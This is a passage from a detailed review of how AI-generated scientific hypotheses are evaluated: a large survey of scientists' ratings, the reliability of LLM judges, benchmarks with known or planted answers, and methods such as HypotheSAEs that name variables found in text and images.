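*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports a much larger survey in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The researchers began with 121,640 preprints, papers posted online before formal publication. A language model extracted the authors' hypotheses, the factual background and the research question from each paper. A filter removed any background or question that was too close to the hypotheses.

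Next, 26 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, proposed hypotheses from the background and question alone. The researchers invited 112,101 authors to rate five AI hypotheses each on the question from their own paper. After passing a short test on the criteria, 5,259 scientists, about one in 20 of those invited, gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

These raters knew their question better than almost anyone. But they also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so their ratings may partly reflect what they think of AI.

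Scientists rated each hypothesis on three scales from 1 to 9. They also rated how likely they would be to study it in a new paper, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows how much this likelihood rating rose with each extra point on the other scales, among hypotheses rated by the same scientist.

| Criterion | What a score of 9 means | Rise in willingness per point |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Very likely to be true, even without a test | 0.31 |
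| Feasibility | Clearly related variables that are possible to measure, and an experiment that is easy to imagine | 0.13 |
| Novelty | Goes well beyond the background by an unconventional route | 0.12 |

Despite its name, the feasibility scale mostly measures whether a hypothesis's variables are clear. A score of 5 means that the variables are identifiable but "lack clear definitions or operationalization", and a score of 1 means that nobody could measure them. The scale doesn't cover mechanisms, but it directly measures one part of interpretability in a survey with thousands of raters.

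Average ratings were around the middle of the scale in every field. As written, a typical hypothesis still needed work before scientists could measure its variables, even though the prompt had told the models to write hypotheses that were "clear, specified, well-reasoned, valid, and actionable". In an earlier pilot with 400 scientists, 241 were at least content with the AI's ideas, and the others described them as plausible on the surface but lacking in substance.

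Clear variables made scientists more willing to pursue a hypothesis, about as much as novelty did. Probability mattered more than twice as much as either. A three-point increase in feasibility went with a rise of about 0.4 points in willingness, and the same increase in probability went with a rise of about 0.9 points. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and more feasible but less novel.

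Senior scientists rated the AI hypotheses about the same as junior scientists did but were slightly less willing to pursue them. A generator that maximized scientists' willingness to pursue its hypotheses would therefore tend to produce safe and familiar ones, and its output would also depend on which scientists its developers asked.

Hypotheses in social science scored lowest on all three scales, though the differences were small. The researchers suggest this is because social scientists work with many competing theories. Feasibility scores may also be low because social science has fewer standard measures than biology or medicine.

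### Predicting no effect

The survey paper's title refers partly to null hypotheses, which predict that one thing has no effect on another. Statisticians routinely test against a null hypothesis that they expect to reject, but the researchers counted only substantive nulls, in which the scientist expects no effect.

One example concerns whether the political mix of posts in people's social media feeds affects how they feel about the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, because hostility between parties comes from stable identities. GPT-4o's hypothesis was that seeing more opposing views would reduce hostility, and the one from OpenAI's o3 was that the effect would depend on how partisan the person was.

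Researchers rarely propose substantive nulls, and language models do so even less often. In a sample of 10,000 papers, 103 included at least one proposed by the authors. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the highest rate in this sample, generated at least one for 33 papers, and o3 did so for two. Giving the models the paper's whole introduction made no consistent difference, and a system that could search the web also generated hardly any. Among papers in the full survey whose authors had proposed a substantive null, 90.6% received none from any model.

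The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. They were prompted for "publishable" and novel hypotheses, and journals have long favored positive results. The authors may also have had preliminary results that suggested no effect. Asking the models for the hypothesis most likely to be true would be an easy way to test how much the prompt matters.

A hypothesis that predicts no effect needs an especially clear operationalization. It has to state how small an effect would count as none, because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. When the researchers analyzed whether scientists who had worked more with AI were more willing to pursue its hypotheses, they set this limit at 0.19 points on the seven-point scale. The data ruled out any effect larger than 0.03 points for a one-standard-deviation difference in experience, so the researchers could conclude that experience with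 AI made practically no difference.

The survey also compared how varied the hypotheses were. Models that answer immediately tended to propose similar hypotheses to one another. Hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were about as varied as those from the human authors.

The researchers also looked for signs of these habits in 39 million abstracts from medicine and social science. The share with no null statement had been falling but rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This is consistent with AI steering scientists away from nulls but doesn't show that AI was the cause. Abstracts also report results, so a change in what scientists study or in how much data they have could produce the same trend.

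### Co-Scientist's rising Elo ratings

Gottweis and colleagues used the Elo ratings from Co-Scientist's tournaments to check whether its hypotheses improve as it spends more time computing. They looked at 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, and divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten equal groups, from the earliest to the latest. Both the highest rating in a group and the average of its top ten ratings rose over time, with no sign of leveling off.

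The groups were the same size and competed in the same tournament, so this is good evidence that the judge favored the later hypotheses, but much weaker evidence that they were better science. Gemini 2.0 both wrote and judged the hypotheses, and feedback from earlier matches could have steered the agents toward whatever this judge rates highly. If the judge overrates impressive but vague mechanisms, for example, more computation could produce more of them and the ratings would still rise.

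For 15 difficult goals, Gottweis and colleagues also entered outputs from five other models and the best guesses of the seven biomedical experts who had set the goals. Co-Scientist eventually earned a higher Elo rating than all of them. But the judge was still part of Co-Scientist, so this is not independent evidence that its ideas were better than the experts'.

Human ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on Gemini. For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who set the goals ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4 and scored their novelty and impact from 1 to 5. The paper describes this evaluation as blinded. Co-Scientist had the best average rank (2.36) and the highest scores for novelty (3.64) and impact (3.09).

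Co-Scientist's lead in rank is tiny. Its average rank across the 11 goals was 2.36, and each of the four systems would have averaged about 2.5 if the experts had ranked them at random. If an expert had placed Co-Scientist two positions lower on one goal, its average would have been 2.55. Gottweis and colleagues note that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

Four language models also compared the outputs for all 15 goals, and all four preferred Co-Scientist's. Two of these models came from OpenAI, so any bias Gemini has toward its own writing can't fully explain the result. The four models could still share other biases, such as one toward long or confident answers.

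### How reliable are LLM judges?

The survey's 25,139 sets of ratings allowed a large comparison of LLM judges with experts. Three models, including one that could search the web, scored the same hypotheses on the same scales. Their scores correlated with the scientists' ratings at 0.35 or less on every criterion. The main problem was that the models gave almost every hypothesis a fairly good score, whereas the scientists often gave very low ones. Telling the models to use the extremes of the scale barely helped.

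Asking a judge to choose between two hypotheses avoids this problem, because the judge can't give both the same score. In direct comparisons, the three models agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, depending on the model and criterion. But their choices often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses, or asked which was worse instead of which was better.

Even a modest position effect can distort a tournament. Suppose two hypotheses are equally good, but the judge picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. If the same one always comes first, the gap between their Elo ratings will tend towards

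400 × log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 70 points

which looks like a real difference in quality. Running every comparison in both orders removes this particular error, at twice the cost.

LLM judges may also favor hypotheses from language models. With the source hidden, DeepSeek-R1's novelty scores averaged 7.30 for the AI hypotheses and 6.20 for the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged 6.67 and 4.36. Neither judge's scores for feasibility or probability differed meaningfully between the two groups.

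This does not clearly prove bias, because the human reviewers in the 2024 study also rated AI ideas as more novel. The survey's design may also have contributed, because the background came from the authors' own introductions. These usually lead up to the authors' hypotheses, which would therefore seem less surprising to any judge. The case for bias would be stronger if independent experts had rated both sets blind and found no difference.

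Other results are more favorable to LLM judges. Before the 2024 study, Si and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on pairs of conference submissions, rewritten as proposals, and it picked the accepted one 71% of the time. They also cite earlier work in which language models agreed with human reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with one another. But when Claude judged the new ideas in the 2024 study, it matched the reviewers' verdicts only 53% of the time, and the reviewer from Sakana's AI Scientist matched them 43% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that some of the conference papers were in Claude's training data.

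These figures are low partly because the human reviewers agreed with each other only 56% of the time, which limits how closely any judge can agree with them. The test also used only about 60 ideas, so none of the judges was clearly better or worse than chance. Si and colleagues add that even high agreement would not show that a judge rates ideas well, since it could be very consistent while relying on superficial cues.

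The survey has a similar limitation, since usually only one scientist rated each hypothesis. But the ratings contain some signal, because a model could learn to predict them. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. On new pairs in biology, it agreed with the scientist 69% of the time on novelty, 67% on probability and 62% on feasibility.

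The researchers compare this with reviewers at 46 conferences, who agreed with each other on 61% of pairs of papers. The comparison is loose because the conference reviewers judged whole papers. The trained model also received the scientist's own hypotheses, so it could have learned that people find ideas like their own less novel. Still, training on expert ratings clearly worked better than prompting a general-purpose model.

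The researchers also trained versions on one criterion at a time. The version trained only on novelty agreed with scientists on feasibility 41% to 49% of the time, depending on the field, so it chose the hypothesis with the less clear or less measurable variables slightly more often than not. A developer who used such a model to select hypotheses would get more novel ones, but could not expect them to have clearer variables.

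## Benchmarks with known answers

Ratings depend on who gives them and which criteria they use. A benchmark reduces this problem by comparing a system's hypotheses with known answers. These can come from a published paper, a rule the benchmark's developers planted in artificial data, or a study that appeared after the model's training data ended. The developers still need a way to decide whether a hypothesis agrees with the known answer when the two are worded differently.

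### Comparing two hypotheses

*DiscoveryBench*, which scores a hypothesis on its context, variables and relation, has 264 tasks based on more than 20 published papers, and 903 synthetic ones. Each task consists of data and a question, such as how socioeconomic status affects women's chances of finishing college compared with men's. GPT-4 splits the answer and the reference into simple claims, pairs up the claims that have the same context, and scores them:

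score = context match × average of (variable match × relation match)

The context and variable matches are F1 scores, which reach 1 only if the answer includes everything in the reference and nothing else. The relation match is 100 for the same relation, 50 for a broader one that includes it, and 0 for anything else.

In an invented example from the news site, the reference is "For political stories, headlines that mention someone being surprised get more clicks," and a system outputs "For political stories, headlines with an exclamation mark get more clicks." If the editors put an exclamation mark on every surprise headline and on no others, both rules pick the same headline in every pair. The system's answer then predicts clicks as well as the reference does, but it names the wrong variable.

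The contexts agree, so the context match is 1. Each hypothesis has two variables, and they share one, clicks. Half of the answer's variables are correct, and the answer includes half of the correct variables, so the variable match is 0.5. The relation is the same, which gives 100. The score is 1 × 0.5 × 100 = 50.

| Answer | Context | Variables | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political stories: exclamation marks get more clicks | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
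| Political stories: surprise is related to clicks | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| All stories: surprise gets more clicks | 0 | | | 0 |

The answer with the wrong variable loses no more credit than the one with the vague relation, although it could do more harm. If surprise attracts readers and exclamation marks don't, an editor who adds exclamation marks to other headlines will gain nothing. The answer also gets half credit for variables because it names clicks, which would have been in the question. A strict judge might give it 0 for the relation because it doesn't mention surprise, but the judge is prompted only to assess whether the two hypotheses exhibit the same relation.

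In 2024, the highest score on the real tasks was about 25 out of 100, from a GPT-4o system that received its score as feedback between attempts. The highest score without that feedback was 16. Systems were better at working out the relation when the question supplied the variables and context than at finding a missing variable or context.

### Recovering a published hypothesis

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, used 1,386 papers from 2024 in 12 disciplines. A language model divided each paper into a research question, background, inspirations and a hypothesis. Experts checked 62 of the papers and found major errors in about 8%. The benchmark then tests three subtasks:

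1. **Retrieval.** The model sees 75 titles and abstracts, including the two or three papers that inspired the hypothesis, and narrows them down to three.
2. **Composition.** The model receives the right inspirations and writes a hypothesis. A judge scores it from 0 to 5 by how many key points of the published hypothesis it covers.
3. **Ranking.** The model compares the published hypothesis with each of 15 alternatives, which a language model generated from wrong or incomplete inspirations.

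The retrieval test is harder than the one for MOOSE-Chem, which hid the right papers among random ones. Here, a third of the decoys are papers that the original paper cites or that have similar titles. GPT-4o still kept 46% of the right inspirations, against 4% expected by chance. Most of the decoys it wrongly kept were closely related to the original paper. It kept 10% of the closest decoys but only 0.1% of those from other disciplines.

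Liu, Yang and colleagues chose papers from 2024 so that they would not be in the models' training data. But some models' training data ran into 2024, and the developers of others had not published a cutoff date. The last column of this table includes only models whose training data ended before 2024.

| Subtask | Best score | Best score with an earlier cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 45.7% (GPT-4o) | 45.7% (GPT-4o) |
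| Composition | 57.5% (Qwen Plus) | 53.4% (GPT-4o) |
| Ranking | 81.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 59.6% (GPT-4o) |

The gap in ranking looks suspicious, but access to more recent papers was clearly not enough to do well, since Gemini 2.0 Flash had training data up to June 2024 and scored only 45%. These models are all old now, and many also tended to pick whichever hypothesis came first. Reversing the order changed Llama 3.1 8B's choice on 92% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on 19%.

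### Memory and guesswork

*Large Language Models* states that a test is fair only if the model's training data does not overlap with the evaluation data. The paper treats hypothesis generation as a kind of prediction, so the same condition applies to it. One way to meet this condition is to use a model with fixed, published weights and test it only on documents that appeared later.

A simpler check is to withhold the data. Llama 3 scored 11.5 on DiscoveryBench's real tasks when it had to guess the answers from the question and a description of the dataset. Systems that used the same model to analyze the data, without feedback on their scores, got between 11.5 and 13.5. Access to the data therefore added at most 2 points, though this doesn't show whether Llama 3 remembered the papers or guessed well.

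Comparing results from before and after a model's training cutoff helps separate prediction from memory. *PreScience* (2026) scored models on predicting what new papers would contribute. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.05 for papers from the month before its cutoff and 5.01 for the month after. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tested how well models rank possible drug targets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores fell by 0.007 after the cutoff, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.035 to a rise of 0.021. Some trials may have been announced before the cutoff but started after it, which could hide a larger drop. Still, memory of particular papers doesn't seem to explain much of the models' performance on these two tasks.

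Good guessing may matter more than memory. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after the model's training cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that were not null. Many published findings are apparently what a well-read person would expect, so a system can match them without remembering or discovering anything. Leaving out the null findings also raises the scores of models that rarely predict no effect.

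### Rules planted in data

Some benchmarks use rules that their developers have newly invented, so no model can remember them. NewtonBench and ActiveSciBench do this for simulated experiments, and *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does it for hypotheses about text. *HypoBench* has 194 datasets in seven real domains and five synthetic ones. In its synthetic election task, a hidden formula determines how each invented person votes, based on features such as opposition to corporate tax cuts. A language model then writes a post that expresses those features. The system being tested is given only the posts and the votes, so it has to find the variables in the text before it can relate them to the votes. In DiscoveryBench, the variables, or the data needed to derive them, are already columns in a table.

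The main score for the synthetic tasks is

discovery rate = share of planted variables found × average correctness of their relations

A system that finds three of four variables and averages 0.8 for their relations scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The exclamation-mark answer would score 0, because it doesn't include the planted variable and gets no credit for naming the outcome. But the discovery rate doesn't penalize wrong variables, so a system can improve its chances by listing many.

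The best model found 93.8% of the simplest rules but 38.8% of those that combined variables in more complex ways. The models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, were from early 2025 or before.

Planting a rule in the data prevents models from memorizing the answer, but they can still guess it. Without seeing any data, all four models scored above 50% on the easiest college admission and shoe sales tasks. When Liu, Huang and colleagues reversed the admission rules, so that students with an F in math got in, most models still found the simple rules, but average discovery rates fell below 15% on the more complex ones.

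*Variable names provide priors* (2026) argues that meaningful names help language models predict numbers in tables from few examples. This is useful when the variables are related in the way their names suggest, but a benchmark with familiar names and sensible rules may overestimate how much a system learns from the data.

### Explanation before novelty

Liu, Huang and colleagues argue that a hypothesis should be judged first on what it explains, and only then on whether it is new. For example, a rejected college applicant who wants to know why needs the right reason, even if it is an ordinary one. Their benchmark, HypoBench, therefore measures explanatory power separately from novelty, mainly by testing how well a language model predicts new cases when given the hypotheses. GPT-4o rates novelty, plausibility and clarity from 1 to 5.

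These are the results on the real datasets for three ways of generating hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy is measured on data from a different source or domain.

| Method | Accuracy | Novelty | Plausibility | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature only | 61.9% | 2.11 | 4.14 | 3.44 |
| Repeated revision using wrongly classified examples | 66.0% | 2.97 | 3.83 | 3.14 |
| Literature and data | 75.3% | 2.69 | 4.22 | 3.58 |

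Repeated revision produced the most novel hypotheses with all four models, but also the least clear with two of them. Combining literature and data was the most accurate method with all four models and the clearest with three. An LLM judge rated clarity, and the differences were small, but they suggest that choosing a method for its accuracy would usually give clearer hypotheses too, and that choosing for novelty alone would sometimes reduce both accuracy and clarity.

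Predictive accuracy also has a weakness, because the exclamation-mark rule would get a perfect score by picking the same headlines as the true rule.

### Testing the claim by intervention

*Searching for What Matters* (October 2026) presents OpenHypBench, a benchmark that would catch this error. It has 351 planted hypotheses in 15 tables, covering areas such as health, finance and education. Each table has 53 to 65 variables and between one and ten million rows. The system receives only the table and an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves. It isn't told which variables matter or how many hypotheses to find.

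Each answer must name the variables, the direction and size of the effect, and any condition under which it holds. For example, one answer is that going more than 47 days without a purchase raises the probability of leaving by six percentage points for all customers.

The developers keep the causal model that generated the data. To check a hypothesis, the evaluator changes the variable named in it, keeps the model's other rules fixed, and measures what happens to the outcome. The claimed effect must be within 10% of the measured effect, so if the measured effect is six points, the claim must be between 5.4 and 6.6. In the headline example, the evaluator would add exclamation marks without adding surprise, see no change in clicks, and reject the hypothesis.

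Precision is the share of a system's distinct hypotheses that pass this test, and recall is the share of planted hypotheses the system finds. All four systems below used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Language model without code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

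The paper introduces HypAgent, which subtracts the variation that its accepted hypotheses already explain and searches what is left, so that it doesn't keep returning to one strong effect. AutoDiscovery, which rewards surprise, may have done worse because a true cause is often unsurprising.

HypAgent missed 172 planted hypotheses. In 53 cases it never found the relevant variable. In the other 119 it found a relevant variable but got the form of the relation or the size of the effect wrong. Relations were the easier part in DiscoveryBench, but its questions often supplied the variables, and it did not require effect sizes to be as exact.

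The results call for caution partly because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the planted hypotheses and made the final decision on which answers matched them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from the same family, so it may tend to propose the same kinds of rules. Testing models from other companies would show how much this affects the results.

### Findings not yet known

In the most demanding design, models propose hypotheses before the answer is known. *Before the Action*, from July 2026, calls this "prospective hypothesis discovery", but its benchmark, HypoArena, only approximates it. The 988 cases come from finished documents in biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, IT failures and accident investigations. A language model rewrites the documents to remove their conclusions, and a second agent checks for leaks. The answers therefore already exist, and the benchmark doesn't test whether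 a hypothesis turns out to be true.

An LLM judge compared hypotheses from 15 models in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with a rating of 1654, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (1653) and GPT-5.4 (1631). The hypotheses from the original documents, included anonymously, came fourth with 1591. Experts' comparisons produced nearly the same ranking of models overall, though agreement was much weaker in biomedicine.

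For scientific cases, the judge considers whether the hypothesis fits the facts provided, goes beyond the obvious and has a sound justification. A separate criterion, usefulness for further investigation, applies only in fields where a model can submit several hypotheses. A scientific hypothesis with unclear variables could lose points for its justification, but no criterion directly covers whether the variables are clear.

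Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models' forecasts with questions built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They judged each model only on advances published after its cutoff. GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism from four options 79% of the time, but when it had to propose its own method, its answers averaged 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists had done. The multiple-choice questions supplied the variables, so the model only had to recognize the right ones.

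GPT-5.4 correctly predicted whether an advance would happen by a given date 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. That is a poor result for anyone who wants to use the model to set research priorities. But the timing of an advance also depends on what scientists choose to study and how fast they publish, so a wrong forecast doesn't mean the model misunderstood the science.

The newest models do much better when they can analyze data. BioStudyBench has 25 tasks from studies published between July and September 2026, after the cutoffs of all eight models tested. An answer passes if its main estimate falls within the study's 95% confidence interval or, for some findings, if it has the right direction and significance.

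| Model | From prior knowledge | With data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% |

Each model does every task with and without data, so the table shows how much the model gains from the analysis and how much it could have guessed. Li and colleagues note that a flawed analysis can still produce the right number. The tasks also come with a research question and the name of a data source, so people have already largely chosen what to study.

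### What a match shows about interpretability

These benchmarks can check whether a system named the right variables, which most rating forms don't check. OpenHypBench is the strictest, since a hypothesis about "emotionally engaging" headlines would fail unless the system tied it to something the evaluator could change. But the table's designers have already defined and measured every column, and a hypothesis about a column as meaningless as dimension 217 could still get full marks.

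Some scoring rules also give little reward for explaining clearly how to measure a variable. ResearchBench's ranking prompt instructs the model to count additional detail neither for nor against a hypothesis. This stops long answers from winning on length, but a hypothesis also gains nothing by explaining how to measure its variables. DiscoveryBench's judge accepts paraphrases of variable names, so it might treat "emotional wording" as a match for "mentions someone being surprised".

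Agreement with a known answer is a limited goal. In ResearchBench's composition task, a hypothesis that differs from the published one scores poorly even if it is equally good, and an equally vague copy of a vague published hypothesis scores well. OpenHypBench avoids the first problem by giving credit for any hypothesis that passes its intervention test, even one that nobody planted.

HypoBench includes a test that comes closer to measuring whether a hypothesis communicates its meaning. One model writes the hypotheses, and another uses them to classify new cases. GPT-4o-mini classified 75.3% of cases correctly using its own hypotheses. Llama 3.1 70B got only 64.5% right with the same hypotheses, slightly worse than the 66.9% it got right without any. Hypotheses from Qwen transferred better to the DeepSeek model, which reached 74.4%.

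One explanation is that GPT-4o-mini worded its hypotheses ambiguously and filled the gaps in its own way. Llama may also be worse at following such instructions, though it reached 76.2% with hypotheses it had written itself. Researchers could run the same test with people by giving them the hypothesis and some new headlines, then checking whether they pick the same headlines as the system.

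## Methods that draw named variables from data

Text and photographs have no named columns, unlike the tables in many benchmarks, so a researcher who wants to know which of their features affect clicks or court decisions has to find the variables first. Several methods from social science and economics are designed to do this.

### Naming what an algorithm found in photographs

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained an algorithm to predict these decisions in one North Carolina county from mug shots alone. The quarter of defendants with the highest predictions went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. For comparison, the gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes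 was 4.8 points. (The algorithm predicts what judges do, not what defendants will do.)

Features that researchers already knew about, such as age, race and how trustworthy a face looks, explained only 22% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions. The rest was like dimension 217, useful for prediction but without a name. Ludwig and Mullainathan found names for part of it in four steps:

1. An image generator creates a realistic face and gradually alters it until the predicted chance of jail is much higher or lower. In one pair, the chance was 13% for one face and 41% for the other.
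2. Participants look at 50 such pairs, guess which person is more likely to go to jail, and learn the answer after each guess.
3. They describe the difference in their own words.
4. Other people rate real mug shots for the feature that the participants named, and the researchers compare these ratings with the algorithm's predictions and the judges' decisions.

People guessed right 51.4% of the time with pairs of real mug shots, barely better than chance. With the altered faces, they reached 67% after 30 pairs, and nearly 40% of them named how well-groomed the person looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan then repeated this while holding grooming roughly constant, and about 22% of the comments mentioned a heavy or full face. Judges jailed well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often. The gap between the top and bottom quarters was 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 for heaviness.

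The researchers did not name the features themselves, because they might have read their own ideas into the faces. They also tested the procedure on age, a feature they already knew. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and about four fifths of their descriptions mentioned age or hair color.

"Well-groomed" is easy to understand but hard to measure. Two people's grooming ratings of the same mug shots had a correlation of only 0.14. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings per photo in their test data, which raises the reliability to about 0.64 by the standard formula, so measuring the variable takes many raters per photo. The method also can't find features that people have no concept for.

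Naming the features made a further test possible. Participants played the judge and saw criminal records next to faces that the researchers had randomly made more or less groomed, or more or less heavy. They jailed the less groomed and thinner-faced people more often. This is good evidence that such features can sway a decision, but Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether the same features influence real judges.

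### HypoGeniC's loop

A language model, rather than participants, can name the variables. HypoGeniC, a method from 2024, prompts a model to generate hypotheses from a few labeled examples, such as headlines and their click rates. It then scores each hypothesis on how well it predicts the labels of further examples. It uses the examples that the hypotheses get wrong to prompt the model for new hypotheses, which replace the lowest-scoring ones.

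According to Movva and colleagues, the scoring uses a bandit method, which treats each hypothesis like a slot machine with an unknown payout. A common rule of this kind is

score = share of correct predictions + α√(ln *t* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples on which the system has tried this hypothesis, *t* is the total number of trials so far, and α sets how strongly the score favors hypotheses with few trials. Suppose two hypotheses have each been right 60% of the time, one in 10 trials and the other in 40. With *t* = 100 and α = 0.5, their scores are 0.94 and 0.77, so the system gives the less-tested one another trial.

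HypoGeniC's model reads only a few examples at a time, and the system has to apply its hypotheses to every training example. Movva and colleagues estimate that running it on 200,000 restaurant reviews would take 78 hours and cost over $500. Their method, HypotheSAEs, took about 20 minutes and cost about $1.

### How HypotheSAEs works

HypotheSAEs saves money by looking for predictive features first and asking a language model to name only those. An existing program turns each text into a vector *x* of 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder then learns a set of directions *f*ⱼ, called features, so that

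*x* ≈ Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*f*ⱼ, with few nonzero *a*ⱼ

where *a*ⱼ is the activation of feature *j*, meaning how strongly it is present in the text. (The full version also adds a constant.) Training makes the sum as close to *x* as possible while keeping only the few largest activations and setting the rest to zero. This encourages features that stand for one thing each, because a headline usually mentions only a few things.

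Here is an invented example with vectors of two numbers and three features: *f*₁ = (0.8, 0.6), *f*₂ = (0.6, −0.8) and *f*₃ = (−1, 0).

| Headline | Vector *x* | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet stunned by what the X-ray showed | (1.6, 1.2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Do you know what is in your tap water? | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Watch this shocked crowd see the bridge fall | (−0.2, 0.6) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

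The first number in the vector rises with *f*₁ and *f*₂ and falls with *f*₃, so it has no single meaning. The activations separate the three features, which seem to be surprise, questions to the reader and video.

Next, the system selects the features that predict clicks. It uses the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients β, which minimizes

(1/*N*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

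where *y*ᵢ is the click rate of headline *i* and *N* is the number of headlines. If the features are standardized and uncorrelated, the penalty simply moves each coefficient toward zero by λ/2. Suppose an ordinary regression gives 0.30 for surprise, −0.20 for questions and 0.04 for video. With λ = 0.1, the lasso gives 0.25, −0.15 and 0, so video drops out. The system adjusts λ until it has as many features as the researcher wants.

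A language model then reads ten texts in which a feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and describes the difference. For *f*₁ it might write "mentions being surprised or shocked". It does this three times. A second model marks whether each description applies to each of 200 texts, and the system keeps the description that best matches the activations. Movva and colleagues call this match "fidelity" and measure it with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

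The last step tests the description on new headlines. The second model marks which ones mention surprise or shock, without using the activations, so the test applies to the words a scientist would read, not only to the hidden feature. A regression then checks whether these marks predict clicks. With 20 hypotheses, each needs a *p*-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

### Results and ratings

Movva and colleagues tested the method on Yelp restaurant reviews, speeches from the US Congress and pairs of headlines from the site Upworthy. They compared it with HypoGeniC, BERTopic and NLParam. BERTopic groups similar texts and labels each group, and NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and then names its units. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset.

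| Method | Significant, out of 60 | Headlines (AUC) | Reviews (R²) | Speeches (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

AUC measures how well the hypotheses together separate two outcomes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. R² is the share of the variation in star ratings that the hypotheses together explain.

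On Wikipedia articles and bills with known categories, HypotheSAEs beat the other methods on eight of nine measures. Most of its mistakes were about scope, such as describing a category of roads in the northeastern United States as "a New York State Route".

Three computational social scientists who had not worked on HypotheSAEs rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. They counted a hypothesis as interpretable if its meaning was clear and they could easily and unambiguously apply it to new examples. By majority vote, 29 of HypotheSAEs' 30 hypotheses were interpretable, 24 were helpful, and 23 were both. The next best method, BERTopic, had seven that were both. This gap is mostly due to BERTopic having only 11 significant hypotheses to rate. The shares that were both are closer, at 77% for HypotheSAEs and 64% for BERTopic.

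The raters judged whether they could apply a hypothesis but didn't have to apply it. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* provides evidence that people can apply such descriptions consistently. Three experts marked 1,000 tweets and Reddit comments for features such as metaphor and politically charged language. Their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves many disputed cases.

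### When a name does not fit

A description can miss what its feature responds to. For one feature of the restaurant reviews, the best of ten descriptions was about disputes over billing or refunds and explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worst was about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem or complaint and explained almost none of it. A scientist who read only the worst description would have rejected a useful variable because of how it was described.

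Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

|*S*(description) − *S*(feature)| ≤ (1 − *m*) / *q*

Precision is how often the feature is active when the description applies, recall is how often the description applies when the feature is active, and *m* is the lower of the two. *q* is the smaller of the share of texts where the feature is inactive and the share where the description does not apply.

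If the feature and the description each cover 10% of headlines, and precision and recall are both 0.84, the proof limits the loss in effect to 0.16/0.9 ≈ 0.18. Of the 15 significant effects that HypotheSAEs found for headlines, 14 were 0.16 or smaller, so any of those 14 could be lost completely within that limit. The evidence that the descriptions work comes from the test on new headlines rather than from this proof.

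A single name can also cover several variables. One hypothesis was that headlines get more clicks if they refer to someone being "surprised, shocked, or unprepared". Suppose that only shock matters, that it raises a headline's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, and that a third of the headlines under this label mention it. The label will then show an average effect of 4 points, even though shock adds 12 and the other two add nothing.

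The size of the autoencoder partly determines how broad each label is. Movva and colleagues explain that a small one might learn a single feature for any mention of price, while a larger one might separate high prices from low ones. If high prices lower ratings and low prices raise them, the combined feature could look irrelevant. They choose the size that predicts best on validation data, so predictive accuracy decides how finely the system divides its variables, even though the method is designed for interpretability.

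### The comparison with random baselines

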